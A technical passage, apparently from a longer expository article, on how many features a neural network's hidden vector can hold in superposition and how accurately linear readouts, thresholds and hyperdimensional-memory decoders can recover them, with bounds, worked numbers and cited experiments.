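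The pseudoinverse also returns the feature list with the smallest sum of squares among all those that produce the hidden vector h. Multiplying that list by W reproduces h exactly, even though the pseudoinverse spreads a single feature of value 1 over thousands of small estimates, so perfect reconstruction of h is no evidence that the feature values are right.

### When a better linear inverse does help

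How much the pseudoinverse helps depends on the ratio of m to d. The matrix W⁺W is a projection, which means that applying it twice is the same as applying it once. It follows that the squares in each of its rows add up to that row's diagonal entry, which is about d/m for random directions. Separating the diagonal from the rest and dividing by the squared signal gives the interference variance relative to the signal. The pseudoinverse multiplies this variance by about

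1 − d/m

compared with the transpose. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the factor is 0.9, and with a million features it is 0.999. With 1,100 features it is 0.09, so the pseudoinverse removes more than nine tenths of the interference variance. If m is at most d and the directions are linearly independent, it removes all of it.

When m is close to d, the pseudoinverse can greatly amplify outside noise. The features then contribute very little to some directions in the hidden space, and the pseudoinverse scales those directions up to compensate. For 1,100 random feature vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it multiplies noise along the weakest direction by about 20.

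The minimum-error or Wiener readout balances the two sources of error. In the form that Frady and colleagues use, it multiplies the plain readout by the inverse covariance of the hidden vector. For uncorrelated features of equal variance this becomes

Wᵀ(WWᵀ + λI)⁻¹h

where λ is the variance of the outside noise per coordinate divided by the variance of a feature value. Without noise, this is the pseudoinverse. As the noise grows, λI dominates the sum and the readout approaches a multiple of the transpose. On a tight frame it is a multiple of the transpose at every noise level, so there is never anything to gain except the right scale.

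Frady and colleagues compared the Wiener readout with the plain one on sequences of M inputs, each with D entries. Every entry at every position needs its own direction, so the number of possible features is m = MD. When the entries were real numbers, the Wiener readout could accurately retrieve nearly d of them, limited mainly by outside noise. Once MD exceeded the number of dimensions, it performed only as well as the plain readout.

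With symbols instead of numbers, only one of the D entries is active at each position, so k equals M. The Wiener readout's advantage still disappeared for large alphabets, because that advantage depends on how many features could be active, not on how many are. Training the input directions and the readout together by gradient descent was no better than optimising the readout alone for fixed random directions.

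*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in 500 dimensions. Correcting the readout for the covariance of the stored vectors clearly helped with an alphabet of 5 symbols, but helped less with 15 and 100. The factor 1 − d/m fits these results. For a sequence of 150 symbols, it predicts that the correction removes about two thirds of the interference variance with an alphabet of 5, and about 3% with an alphabet of 100.

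The Wiener readout can also help when m is far above d, if the features are correlated or differ in variance. Shi and colleagues point out that the feature values may vary only within a subspace that a linear readout can recover. For example, if texts on some subject involve only 800 of the 10,000 features, the other 9,200 cause no interference on those texts. A linear readout fitted to those texts can recover all 800 features exactly if their directions are linearly independent and there is no outside noise, but it would fail on texts that involve other features.

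Better inversion also takes more computation. The number of operations needed to invert the covariance matrix grows with the cube of d, and Frady and colleagues report that the inversion took over 14 hours for a network of 8,000 neurons.

Removing interference doesn't always change the result much. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small model with 100 features in 1,000 dimensions. That is enough room for every feature to have an orthogonal direction, but the directions are random and still overlap, so reading the output with the transpose leaves some interference. When the model was retrained with the exact pseudoinverse and no other changes, the loss stayed within 1% and the errors were spread over the features in the same way. The model processes its 100 features with only 50 neurons, which is probably a much larger source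 of error than the readout.

### How finely a value can be read

Interference limits the precision of feature values as well as the detection of features. Suppose that active values lie between 0 and some maximum a. If k features are near the maximum, the interference has a standard deviation of about a√(k/d). Dividing the range by this gives

√(d/k)

as a rough count of the values a readout can distinguish. The maximum cancels out, so a network can't gain precision by using larger values. In 1,000 dimensions the count is 10 with ten active features, but only 3 with a hundred, when the readout tells us little more than whether a feature is on or off.

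Even this count is too high for reliable reading, because rounding to the nearest value is wrong more than half the time when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart. Spacing them four standard deviations apart reduces the error rate to about 5%, but with ten active features, only three values then fit, such as 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

The typical overlap in this calculation is the root mean square, 1/√d, because interference adds up overlaps of every size. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to a larger figure of about √(8 ln m / d), or 0.27 in the running example. That figure is an upper bound for all pairs at once, and it is higher than even the largest overlap we would expect among the 10,000 directions.

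In the version with the logarithm, the noise would be as strong as the signal at only 14 active features, but the correct figure is 1,000. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, that version would allow fewer than three active features, even though orthogonal directions could carry all 100 without interference. A logarithm of m does enter when all m readouts must be right on the same input, which is a stricter requirement than a typical readout being accurate.

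Frady and colleagues measure precision in bits instead of distinct values. If the stored values are independent and Gaussian, and r is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, a readout carries ½ log₂(1 + r) bits about its value. Without outside noise, r is d/(k − 1) for the transpose. The formula assumes that we already know which k features are active. For 1,000 dimensions it gives:

| Active features k | Interference on an active feature | Bits per value | Bits in total |
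|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.7 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 500 |

The total information keeps growing as more values share the space, although each value becomes less precise. It approaches 0.72 bits per dimension, or about 720 bits here, as the individual readouts become almost useless. A network that relies on a few accurate values must therefore keep far fewer features active than one that relies on many rough ones.

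The transpose readout causes this loss of precision, and the hidden vector may contain much more information than the readout recovers. Shi and colleagues note that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of distinguishable messages only if we also assume limited precision or noise. If each of 1,000 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, h can hold 8,000 bits. In the triangle example, changing only the decoder recovered a value that ReLU had lost.

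### Items bound to keys

A sum of feature directions doesn't record which features belong together. A red square beside a blue circle gives the same sum as a blue square beside a red circle. The hyperdimensional memory models that came before research on superposition in language models solve this with binding. Binding combines two vectors into a third that resembles neither. To store a red square and a blue circle, the memory binds "square" to "red" and "circle" to "blue", then adds the two results.

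The simplest version uses vectors of random signs, +1 or −1, and binds two of them by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate. Writing this product as ∘, the stored vector is

s = key₁∘item₁ + key₂∘item₂

Any sign multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying s by key₁ gives

key₁∘s = item₁ + key₁∘key₂∘item₂

Reading an item back with the approximate inverse is called unbinding. It returns the wanted item plus a term that looks like a random vector. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) uses the same scheme to pass several inputs through a neural network at once.

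With 50 pairs, the wanted item comes with 49 unwanted terms, whose sum is about seven times as long as the item. The result is mostly noise, but the clean-up step can still identify the item by looking for the closest known one. If we scale the item vectors to length 1, the result's inner product with the correct item is 1 plus an error of about 0.22 in 1,000 dimensions. Its inner product with any other item is only an error of about that size. The clean-up step chooses the item with the largest inner product, and if that item is correct, the noise is removed completely.

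In Plate's holographic reduced representations, even a memory with a single pair returns a noisy item. Binding an item to a key is circular convolution, which multiplies the item by a square matrix A whose columns are copies of the key, each shifted by one more position. The survey by Kleyko and colleagues describes unbinding as circular correlation, which is multiplication by Aᵀ. The diagonal entries of AᵀA are close to 1, and the other entries are the overlaps of the key with shifted copies of itself, typically about 1/√d in size. Unbinding is therefore a second approximate inversion by a transpose, and the new overlaps add more noise. For one pair, the noise vector is about as long as the item, but it disturbs the comparison with the list only about as much as one more stored pair would.

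Unlike W, the matrix A is square, so it can have an exact inverse. If a key's Fourier coefficients all have magnitude 1, A is orthogonal and its transpose undoes the binding exactly, though the noise from the other stored pairs remains.

Clean-up needs a list of items in memory to compare with and returns one of them, so it can't restore a feature value that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Menet and colleagues face the same problem with photographs, since a network has no list of every image it might receive. They train the network to keep the bound inputs nearly orthogonal as they pass through its layers. Processing four images at once reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on two standard image-recognition tests.

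## The width needed to read every combination of active features

When 50 of 10,000 features are active in 1,000 random dimensions, the interference on a typical readout is about 0.22, but some combinations cause much more. For any one feature, the 50 others that overlap it most have an average overlap of about 0.09. If those 50 are active with value 1 and the feature itself is absent, its readout is about 4.6 instead of 0. A uniform guarantee has to cover all of the roughly 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 10,000.

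The precise demand is for one embedding W and one list of probes v₁, …, vₘ such that

|vᵢ·Wf − fᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every input f with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. Here ε is the error allowed in a readout, no longer a cap on overlaps. If features are simply on or off, ε = 1/2 is enough, because a threshold at one half then identifies the active ones.

Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012), in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, give a practical reason to require a guarantee that covers every input. In their example, several servers send compressed summaries of their databases to a central server, which sends back its estimates. If the servers' later data depend on those estimates, the data also depend on the matrix used for compression. A guarantee that covers only inputs chosen independently of the matrix then no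 longer applies.

### A width that is enough

Suppose that the readout is the transpose and that the coherence of the embedding is μ. The error on feature i is then at most μ times the sum of the other active features' absolute values. Nelson and colleagues prove the bound in this form, which doesn't require sparsity, since a thousand features of value 0.001 count as much as one of value 1. With at most k active features, none larger than 1, the error is at most kμ, so the readout meets the demand if

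μ < ε/k

This condition is a coherence certificate. It needs only one number, the largest overlap, to certify every combination of k features.

Random directions can keep every overlap below √(4 ln m / d), as the union bound showed. Setting this equal to ε/k gives a sufficient width of

d = 4k² ln m / ε²

Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound in the same way. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of stored features, so for fixed k and ε that number can grow exponentially with d. The bound grows quadratically with the number of active features, k, because the certificate requires overlaps to shrink like 1/k and random overlaps shrink only like 1/√d.

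Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing derive the corresponding guarantee for sets of items in a hyperdimensional memory in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020). Thresholding at one half reads every set of at most k items correctly if the coherence μ is below 1/(2k). With outside noise, it still works if kμ plus the largest projection of the noise on any item's direction is below 1/2.

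### Two active features out of ten thousand

Certifying a threshold at one half requires a coherence below 0.25 for k = 2 and below 0.167 for k = 3. The random embedding has a coherence of about 0.18. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) derives a limiting distribution in which about 90% of such embeddings have a coherence between 0.17 and 0.19. The random embedding therefore meets the requirement for k = 2, but fewer than one in a hundred would meet it for k = 3.

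Raising the threshold slightly allows one more active feature. The readout is at most kμ for an absent feature and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for a present one, so some threshold separates them whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. With a coherence of μ = 0.18, a threshold of 0.6 works for k = 3. Cai and Jiang cite the same inequality as a classical condition under which a nonlinear decoder can recover every value exactly.

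The certificate is conservative because it assumes that all k active features have the largest possible overlap with the same feature. With a threshold of one half, a random embedding almost certainly works for k = 3 as well. But for k = 4, we should expect some features to have four others whose overlaps with them add up to more than 0.5, and for k = 5, a typical feature has five such others. The true limit for random directions is therefore only slightly higher than the certified one.

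Even two active features leave little room for noise. With a coherence of 0.18, their interference may take up 0.36 of the allowed 0.5, leaving a margin of 0.14. By the results of Thomas and colleagues, this is enough for any noise vector shorter than 0.14, in any direction. If the noise is independent and Gaussian in each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.026, it stays within this margin with 99% probability. Such a noise vector has a length of about 0.8, but very little of it points along any one feature.

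Deliberately placed directions do much better than random ones. The polynomial arrangement has a coherence of 1/30 in 930 dimensions, which guarantees that a threshold at one half correctly reads every combination of k = 14 active features. The Welch bound implies that no arrangement of 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions can have this coherence guarantee beyond k = 16.

The general width that Nelson and colleagues give for such codes replaces the factor ln m in the random width with (ln m / ln(k/ε))², up to constants. Jain describes a theorem by Alon and Klartag that gives another improvement. Applied to orthogonal vectors, the theorem provides separate probes and feature directions in a width of order (k²/ε²) ln(2 + ε²m/k²). Jain obtains the same order with a single set of vectors. The logarithm becomes small as k approaches √m, but the factor k² remains.

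### Why no linear readout can do much better

Shi and colleagues point out that a limit on what coherence can certify is not a limit on linear readouts. Better probes might cancel interference that the transpose lets through, as the probes for "cat" and "happy" did. Garg and colleagues, who presented their result at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, show that even the best probes need a width of at least

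C (k² / ln k) ln(m/k)

for k of at least 2, where the positive constant C depends only on ε. The theorem requires ε > √5·k^{3/2}/√m, which is the same as m > 5k³/ε².

Some condition of this kind is necessary, because d = m is always enough. Garg and colleagues consider it minor because they are mainly interested in k up to the order of log m, but it matters at practical sizes. With ε = 1/2 and 10,000 features, the theorem applies only up to k = 7. For k = 50, it requires more than 2.5 million features.

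The proof uses the matrix M = VᵀW, where the columns of V are the probes. The entry in row i and column j is vᵢ·wⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. Since the vectors vᵢ and wⱼ are d-dimensional, M has rank at most d. Each probe must read its own feature to within ε, so every diagonal entry exceeds 1 − ε. The sum of any k off-diagonal entries in a row is the readout of an absent feature when k others are active with value 1, so its absolute value must be less than ε.

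Suppose that d is below the claimed bound. After we divide each row by its diagonal entry, Alon's rank bound implies that M has an off-diagonal entry larger than about ε/k. The demand allows one such entry, so this isn't yet a contradiction. But the rank bound depends only logarithmically on the number of rows, so it is almost as strong for much smaller matrices. If we keep only the rows and columns of any r = m/(4k + 1) features, the smaller matrix also has rank at most d, so it must also have a large off-diagonal entry. With 10,000 features and k = 2, any 1,111 features therefore include a pair in which one probe responds too strongly to the other feature.

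The features can be treated as points in a graph, with two points joined if the probe for either feature responds to the other by more than ε/k. Any r points in this graph include at least two that are joined. By Turán's theorem, the graph with the fewest lines that meets this condition divides the points into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a group. For k = 2, that means 1,110 groups of about nine features with 36 pairs each, or 40,000 lines in total. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of M, so the 10,000 rows contain at least four large entries on average. In general, some row has at least 2k large entries.

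By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of those 2k entries have the same sign. Activating the corresponding k features with value 1 makes their interference add up to more than k × ε/k = ε, which violates the requirement. So d cannot be below the bound.

The division by ln k comes from the factor ln(1/ε) in Alon's rank bound. It can't be dropped for every m, because when m is a fixed power of k, such as k⁴, the lower bound and the width of the codes are both of order k².

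### Numbers for the running example

The constant C is unspecified, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how large k can be for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, but we can use a cruder argument. Let ε = 1/2 and divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, which is more than 1/2. Since feature values may be negative, we can choose their signs so that all the interference has the same sign. The absolute values of any k off-diagonal entries in a row must therefore sum to less than 1.

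This forces nearly all the entries in the row to be below 1/k, and their squares add up to at most (m − 1)/k² as long as that bound is at least 1. The eigenvalue argument for the minimum total overlap works for M too, with singular values in place of eigenvalues, so the squared off-diagonal entries in a row add up to at least m/d − 1 = 9 on average. Since 9,999/k² falls below 9 at k = 34, no linear readout can recover every combination of 34 features to within 1/2.

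The table gives widths for 10,000 features and ε = 1/2. The first two widths are sufficient, one for random directions and the other for polynomials with the best choice of prime and degree. The last width is the lower bound from the crude argument.

| Active features k | Random directions | Polynomials | Minimum for any linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 590 | 110 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 506 | 25 |
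| 10 | 14,700 | 506 | 99 |
| 20 | 58,900 | 1,806 | 385 |
| 50 | 368,000 | 10,506 | 2,000 |

No more than 10,000 dimensions are needed here, since that is enough to give each feature its own. The random formula gives a width above 10,000 once k reaches 9. The crude minimum rules out very little for small k because it lacks the logarithm, but it becomes informative at the values of k that sparse autoencoders use. For 80,000 features in 5,120 dimensions, the size of the Qwen example, it rules out reading every combination of k = 100 active features but doesn't settle whether k = 50 is possible.

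### Probes and feature directions

The lower-bound proof uses only the responses vᵢ·wⱼ, so it leaves feature directions free to overlap, as those for "cat" and "happy" did. Garg and colleagues give a construction that takes this much further. Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and add two more vectors, a and b. Then set

wᵢ = cᵢ + λa, vᵢ = cᵢ + λb

for some number λ. All the feature directions now share a component along a, and all the probes share one along b.

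The construction is simplest if a and b are unit vectors along two separate extra dimensions. The response vᵢ·wⱼ is then exactly cᵢ·cⱼ, so the readout is as good as before. For λ = 3, however, after all vectors are rescaled to length 1, any two feature directions have an overlap of about 0.9, and each feature direction has an overlap of only 0.1 with its own probe. Someone who measured only the feature directions would wrongly conclude that the features were hard to tell apart.

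The drawback is that the vectors are longer. For λ = 3, each probe is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as cᵢ, so it picks up 3.2 times as much random outside noise. Garg and colleagues show that limiting the vectors' lengths removes most of the freedom to choose their directions. If probes and feature vectors have length at most 1 and ε = 0.1, each feature's direction must have an overlap of at least 0.9 with its own probe, and two feature directions can overlap by at most 0.55. As ε approaches zero, each probe must line up with its feature.

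A sparse autoencoder also has two vectors for each feature, one in its encoder and one in its decoder. Garg and colleagues see no need to decide which is the feature's true direction, because the encoder vector reads the feature and the decoder vector represents it.

Strongly overlapping feature directions also make the readout sensitive to errors in the probes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, consider probes that each differ from the ideal by a vector of length at most η. This difference adds an error of at most η times the length of h to each readout. With 50 active features of value 1 and orthogonal unit directions, h has length 7. If each pair of directions overlaps by 0.9, h has length 47, so the same small error in a probe can change the readout by almost seven times as much.

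Lu and colleagues also tested whether overlap between concept vectors predicts mistakes, using small transformers trained on SCAN, a synthetic language of commands such as "jump twice". They measured how much the vectors for each command's concepts overlapped. In a 64-dimensional model that had seen 4% of the distinct commands, the correlation between this overlap and a correct answer was −0.22. The model tended to make more mistakes on commands with more overlap, but the relationship was weak and doesn't show that inaccurate probes caused the mistakes.

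### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron adds a bias to a linear readout and applies an activation function such as ReLU. For on-or-off features, the quadratic width is still needed. If an increasing activation function gives a positive output exactly when a feature is present, then the weighted sum inside it must be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a fixed threshold on the weighted sum would detect the feature equally well.

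Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for such thresholds, with almost the same argument. If each of k features interferes by about 1/k, the total can push an absent feature above its threshold or a present one below it. They state the result for k < √m, but the step that uses Alon's rank bound needs m to be more than about 4k³. For 10,000 features, this limits k to 13, while the stated range allows k up to 99.

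ReLU did help in the triangle, where it turned false readings of −0.5 into zeros. A threshold already separated those readings from the correct reading of 1, so ReLU improved the estimated values without making any new combination distinguishable.

Vompa applies the result to sparse autoencoders, whose standard encoders consist of one linear step and an activation function. On this view, a language model could store features too densely for such an encoder to read, which might explain why sparse autoencoders handle new combinations of familiar features poorly. The argument fits ReLU encoders best because the proof assumes fixed thresholds. Many newer encoders keep the k largest readouts on each input, so their threshold varies by input and the proof doesn't directly cover them.

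### Averages and longer decoders

The lower bound applies when rare combinations must be read as accurately as common ones, so average accuracy on a particular distribution of inputs can be high even at widths far below the bound. A network also doesn't necessarily need all m readouts. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ probes, so it can't extract an exponential number of features one by one.

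The bound also doesn't apply to decoders that can take several steps and use their first estimates to correct later ones. Optimisation methods can recover every combination exactly with a width of order k ln(m/k), which grows almost linearly with k. Small networks fall between a single neuron and a full optimisation, and Garg and colleagues leave open how much width a two-layer decoder would need.

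## The width needed to read almost every combination

The widths in the previous section are large because they cover the worst combination of active features for every readout. Most combinations cause much less interference. If 50 overlaps of the typical size, 0.03, all had the same sign, they would add 1.6 to a readout. When the signs are random, most of the overlaps cancel. Their sum behaves like a random walk and grows with the square root of the number of overlaps, so the typical interference is only 0.22.

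The sum of k overlaps of size 1/√d is k/√d if they all have the same sign and about √(k/d) if their signs are random. Keeping the sum below a fixed tolerance takes a width d proportional to k² in the first case and to k, up to logarithmic factors, in the second. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) notes that the worst case typically doesn't occur in random simulations, so average behaviour often describes a decoder's performance better.

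### From one readout to all of them

Take any set of k features, chosen without looking at the embedding, and give each of them the value 1. If the coordinates of W are random signs divided by √d, the interference on an absent feature is the sum of k overlaps, and each overlap is the sum of d products. The interference is therefore 1/d times a sum of kd independent random signs. The argument that bounded a single overlap works for this longer sum too, and gives

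P(|interference| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

An active feature receives interference from only k − 1 others, so the same bound covers it. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m readouts is off by ε or more is at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)). This is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, with ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this width is about 5,800. The coherence certificate needed 368,000 random dimensions for the same k. In 1,000 dimensions, the formula guarantees 99% reliability up to k = 8.

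The derivation also explains the second factor of k in the uniform guarantee. There are roughly 10¹³⁵ sets of 50 features, so a union bound over all of them multiplies the probability of failure by 10¹³⁵. This raises the logarithm from 14.5 to about 325 and the width to about 130,000. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to k, so the width, which already had one factor of k, becomes roughly proportional to k².

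Thomas and colleagues prove the fixed-set guarantee for random codewords whose coordinates can come from any distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They note that earlier work on hyperdimensional memories, including Plate's, reached the same linear scaling through the central limit theorem. Their bound holds at every finite width, whereas that theorem is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

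Vompa extends the guarantee to feature values between −1 and 1 and to hidden vectors with outside noise. The values may depend on each other in any way, but not on W. The k in the exponent then becomes the sum of the squared feature values, which is at most k. Vompa's directions are uniform on the sphere. The proof shows that each even moment of an overlap is at most that of a Gaussian with variance 1/d, which gives the same exponential bound.

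Vompa reserves a share α of the tolerance for noise and leaves the rest for interference. The required width grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², and the permitted noise per coordinate shrinks like 1/√(ln m). Splitting the tolerance simplifies the proof but is wasteful, because interference and noise rarely reach their limits together. If their variances are added instead, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions adds as much error as ten more active features.

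A fixed-set guarantee bounds the probability that a randomly drawn embedding fails on a given set, but a network has only one embedding for all sets. If each set fails with probability at most δ, the share of sets that fail, averaged over embeddings, is also at most δ. So no more than a fraction √δ of embeddings can fail on more than a fraction √δ of sets. With δ = 1/10,000, at least 99% of random embeddings correctly read at least 99% of all sets. For k = 50, this takes about 7,600 dimensions.

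### Thresholding in sparse regression

Statisticians studied the same readout, called one-step thresholding, to pick out the few variables that explain some data. It projects the data onto each variable's direction and keeps the variables with large projections. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, trace some of the earliest results for it to Donoho, who concluded that it works as long as k is at most about the inverse of the coherence. With many more features than dimensions, the Welch bound then limits k to about √d, which is known as the square-root bottleneck.

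Later proofs avoided the bottleneck by giving a weaker guarantee than a uniform one. *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* bounds thresholding's failure probability by adding the risk for active features to the risk for inactive ones. *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* gives a high-probability guarantee for one given signal and a random matrix.

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal analysed a decoder that knows k and picks the k features with the largest absolute readouts (*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, 2008). They proved that, for Gaussian directions, equal feature values and no noise, the probability of finding the right set approaches 1 as k and m grow, if d is more than 8k ln(m − k). The fixed-set width for ε = 1/2 also has a leading term of 8k ln m. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the condition holds up to k = 13. Their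 simulations used 100 features, up to 20 of them active, and 25 to 1,000 dimensions. The predicted width, adjusted for noise, matched the point at which the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

Bajwa and colleagues instead fix the embedding and choose the active set at random. This is closer to the case of a trained network, because the conditions concern one particular W and a computer can check them quickly. One condition limits the coherence, and the other limits the average coherence, which is found by averaging each feature's overlaps with all the others and taking the largest absolute value of these averages. The second condition is needed because small overlaps could all be positive, and interference would then add up instead of cancelling for every active set.

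Thresholding finds most sets of up to order d/ln m features if the coherence is close to 1/√d, the average coherence is at most about 1/d, and the features' values are similar in size. Random directions meet the two coherence conditions up to logarithmic factors. However, the theorem's constants are too strict for the running example. The theorem requires a coherence of at most 0.1/√(2 ln m), which is 0.023 for 10,000 features, but no arrangement of that many directions in 1,000 dimensions has a coherence below the Welch bound of 0.030. Simulations by Bajwa and colleagues suggest that a constant in the threshold is larger than necessary.

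### Where the readout breaks down in 1,000 dimensions

Guarantees of this kind are conservative, but the expected number of errors can be estimated directly. Suppose that active features have the value 1 and that a decoder reports every feature whose transpose readout exceeds 0.5. The interference is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small independent terms. An absent feature causes a false detection when its interference exceeds 0.5, which has probability Q(0.5/√(k/d)), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The decoder misses an active feature when its interference is below −0.5, which has probability Q(0.5/√((k − 1)/d)). Multiplying the first probability by the number of absent features, m − k, gives the expected number of false detections, and multiplying the second by the number of active features, k, gives the expected number of misses.

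| Active features k | Interference on an absent feature | Expected false detections | Expected missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | less than 0.000001 |
| 13 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 126 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 564 | 5.6 |

With 13 active features, the decoder reads about 94% of sets without error. With 25, it nearly always finds every active feature but also reports about eight inactive ones. With 50, fewer than three in ten of the features it reports are active. Accuracy falls quickly because the width appears in an exponent. Going from 13 to 25 active features doubles the variance of the interference but makes false detections more than a hundred times as common.

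False detections outnumber misses because there are so many more absent features than active ones, although each individual readout is about equally likely to be wrong. A higher threshold therefore does better. The total number of errors is smallest where the two kinds of feature are equally likely to produce a given readout, which is approximately at

1/2 + (k/d) ln((m − k)/k)

For k = 25 this threshold is 0.65, and the expected number of errors falls from about 8 to 0.5. For k = 50 it is about 0.76, and the expected errors go from 126 false detections and 0.6 misses to about 3 false detections and 7 misses. Setting the threshold this way requires a rough estimate of how many features are active.

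### Choosing among candidates

Decoding is easier when exactly one of D candidates is known to be present and the decoder only has to identify which. In the sequence memories of Frady and colleagues, for example, each of the k positions holds one symbol from an alphabet of D, and the decoder chooses the symbol with the largest readout.

Measured in standard deviations of the interference, the correct symbol's readout is on average √(d/k) higher than the others. Let x be the interference on the correct symbol in these units. Each of the D − 1 wrong symbols then reads lower with probability Φ(x + √(d/k)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian variable. Treating the readouts as independent and averaging over x gives the retrieval accuracy

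p = ∫ (1/√(2π)) exp(−x²/2) [Φ(x + √(d/k))]^(D−1) dx

The accuracy depends only on d/k and the number of candidates, D. As d/k shrinks, the accuracy approaches 1/D, the same as random guessing. With 50 symbols in 1,000 dimensions, the accuracy is 98.6% for an alphabet of 27 (the letters and a space) and 72% for an alphabet of 10,000.

When errors are rare, Frady and colleagues approximate the error rate by

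(D − 1)/2 × exp(−d/(4k))

so the width again grows like k times a logarithm. The exponent is twice as large as the d/(8k) for a threshold at one half, and choosing the largest readout therefore takes about half the width for the same error rate. A wrong candidate has to overcome the full gap of 1 between it and the correct one, whereas a readout has to move by only 1/2 to cross the threshold. The interference on the two candidates has twice the variance when we subtract one from the other, but this only partly offsets the larger gap. The approximation is rough, since it predicts an error rate of 8.8% in the 27-symbol example, where the integral gives 1.4%.

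The theory matched simulations even when 10% of the positions were empty and the decoder used a threshold to detect them, and when noise was added. Flipping a random share q of the signs in the vector used for a readout multiplies √(d/k) by about 1 − 2q, so flipping 10% of them reduces accuracy as much as losing 36% of the dimensions.

### Bits per dimension

Frady and colleagues also calculated how much information such a memory returns. A symbol retrieved with accuracy p carries

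p log₂(pD) + (1 − p) log₂(D(1 − p)/(D − 1))

bits, and multiplying by k/d gives the bits per dimension. For 27 symbols the maximum is nearly 0.4, and for large alphabets it exceeds 0.5. Plate's earlier analysis had shown that at least 0.16 was possible. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, an earlier version of the theory, put the capacity at about half a bit and found that a recurrent network trained for the task did no better.

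The maximum occurs where individual readouts are unreliable. For an alphabet of 27 symbols in 1,000 dimensions, it falls at roughly 160 stored symbols, of which the decoder retrieves only about two thirds correctly. A memory that must be nearly error-free holds less information. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a threshold at one half can reliably read at most about 13 active features. Identifying those 13 takes about 140 bits, or 0.14 bits per dimension.

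Without superposition, a vector of random signs can carry up to one bit per dimension, because it can label one of about 2ᵈ items. For a network of 100 neurons, Frady and colleagues found that storing two items at once lowered the maximum to around 0.5 bits per neuron, and storing many lowered it to about 0.2.

### Experiments on how much a sum can hold

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) measured these limits directly in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. They tested eleven versions of these architectures, which are also called hyperdimensional memories. For each, they drew 1,000 random vectors, combined k of them into one, with k between 2 and 50, and looked for the k stored vectors most similar to the result. They repeated this ten times for each of 33 widths from 4 to 1,156 dimensions, and recorded the width at which 99% of the retrieved vectors were correct. This width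 grew roughly linearly with k. With k fixed at 10, the number of stored vectors could grow exponentially with the width, as the logarithm in the formula predicts.

The versions with dense binary vectors needed the most width, those with real-valued vectors needed slightly less, and those with complex or sparse binary vectors needed the least. The integral doesn't depend on the kind of vector, but the widths differ because the versions combine vectors and count dimensions differently. The dense binary memories round the sum to two values per coordinate. For large k, this reduces the squared signal-to-interference ratio to about 2/π of its original value, so the memory needs about 57% more dimensions. The sparse binary memories combine vectors with a logical OR, so they don't store a sum. Complex coordinates have a real and an imaginary part. Frady and colleagues counted both parts as dimensions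 and found no advantage for complex vectors, whereas Schlegel and colleagues counted each coordinate as one dimension and kept only its angle.

In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) report what look like higher capacities. They compared the sum of k random vectors with those k vectors and with k others. Their stricter criterion requires the cosine similarity between the sum and most of its members to stay above 3/√d. By that criterion, the sum could hold about 25, 50 and 100 vectors in 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions. It could hold twice as many by their weaker criterion, which lowers the threshold to 2/√d.

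This similarity is about 1/√k, so it falls to the two thresholds at k = d/9 and k = d/4, close to the measured capacities. But near those values of k, the decoder would miss almost half of the stored vectors. The test also included only as many absent vectors as present ones. With 10,000 features, even the stricter threshold would produce about 13 false detections per input, so these capacities don't carry over to a large set of features.

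Vompa tested the transpose readout in the form used here, with k from 2 to 24, m from 512 to 4,096 and d from 64 to 512. It ran 40,000 trials for each combination, each with a random set of active features of value 1 and no outside noise. A trial failed if any of the m readouts was off by more than a tolerance, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Vompa compared the failure rate with an estimate that replaces the exponential bound for each readout with a Gaussian tail and adds up the m probabilities.

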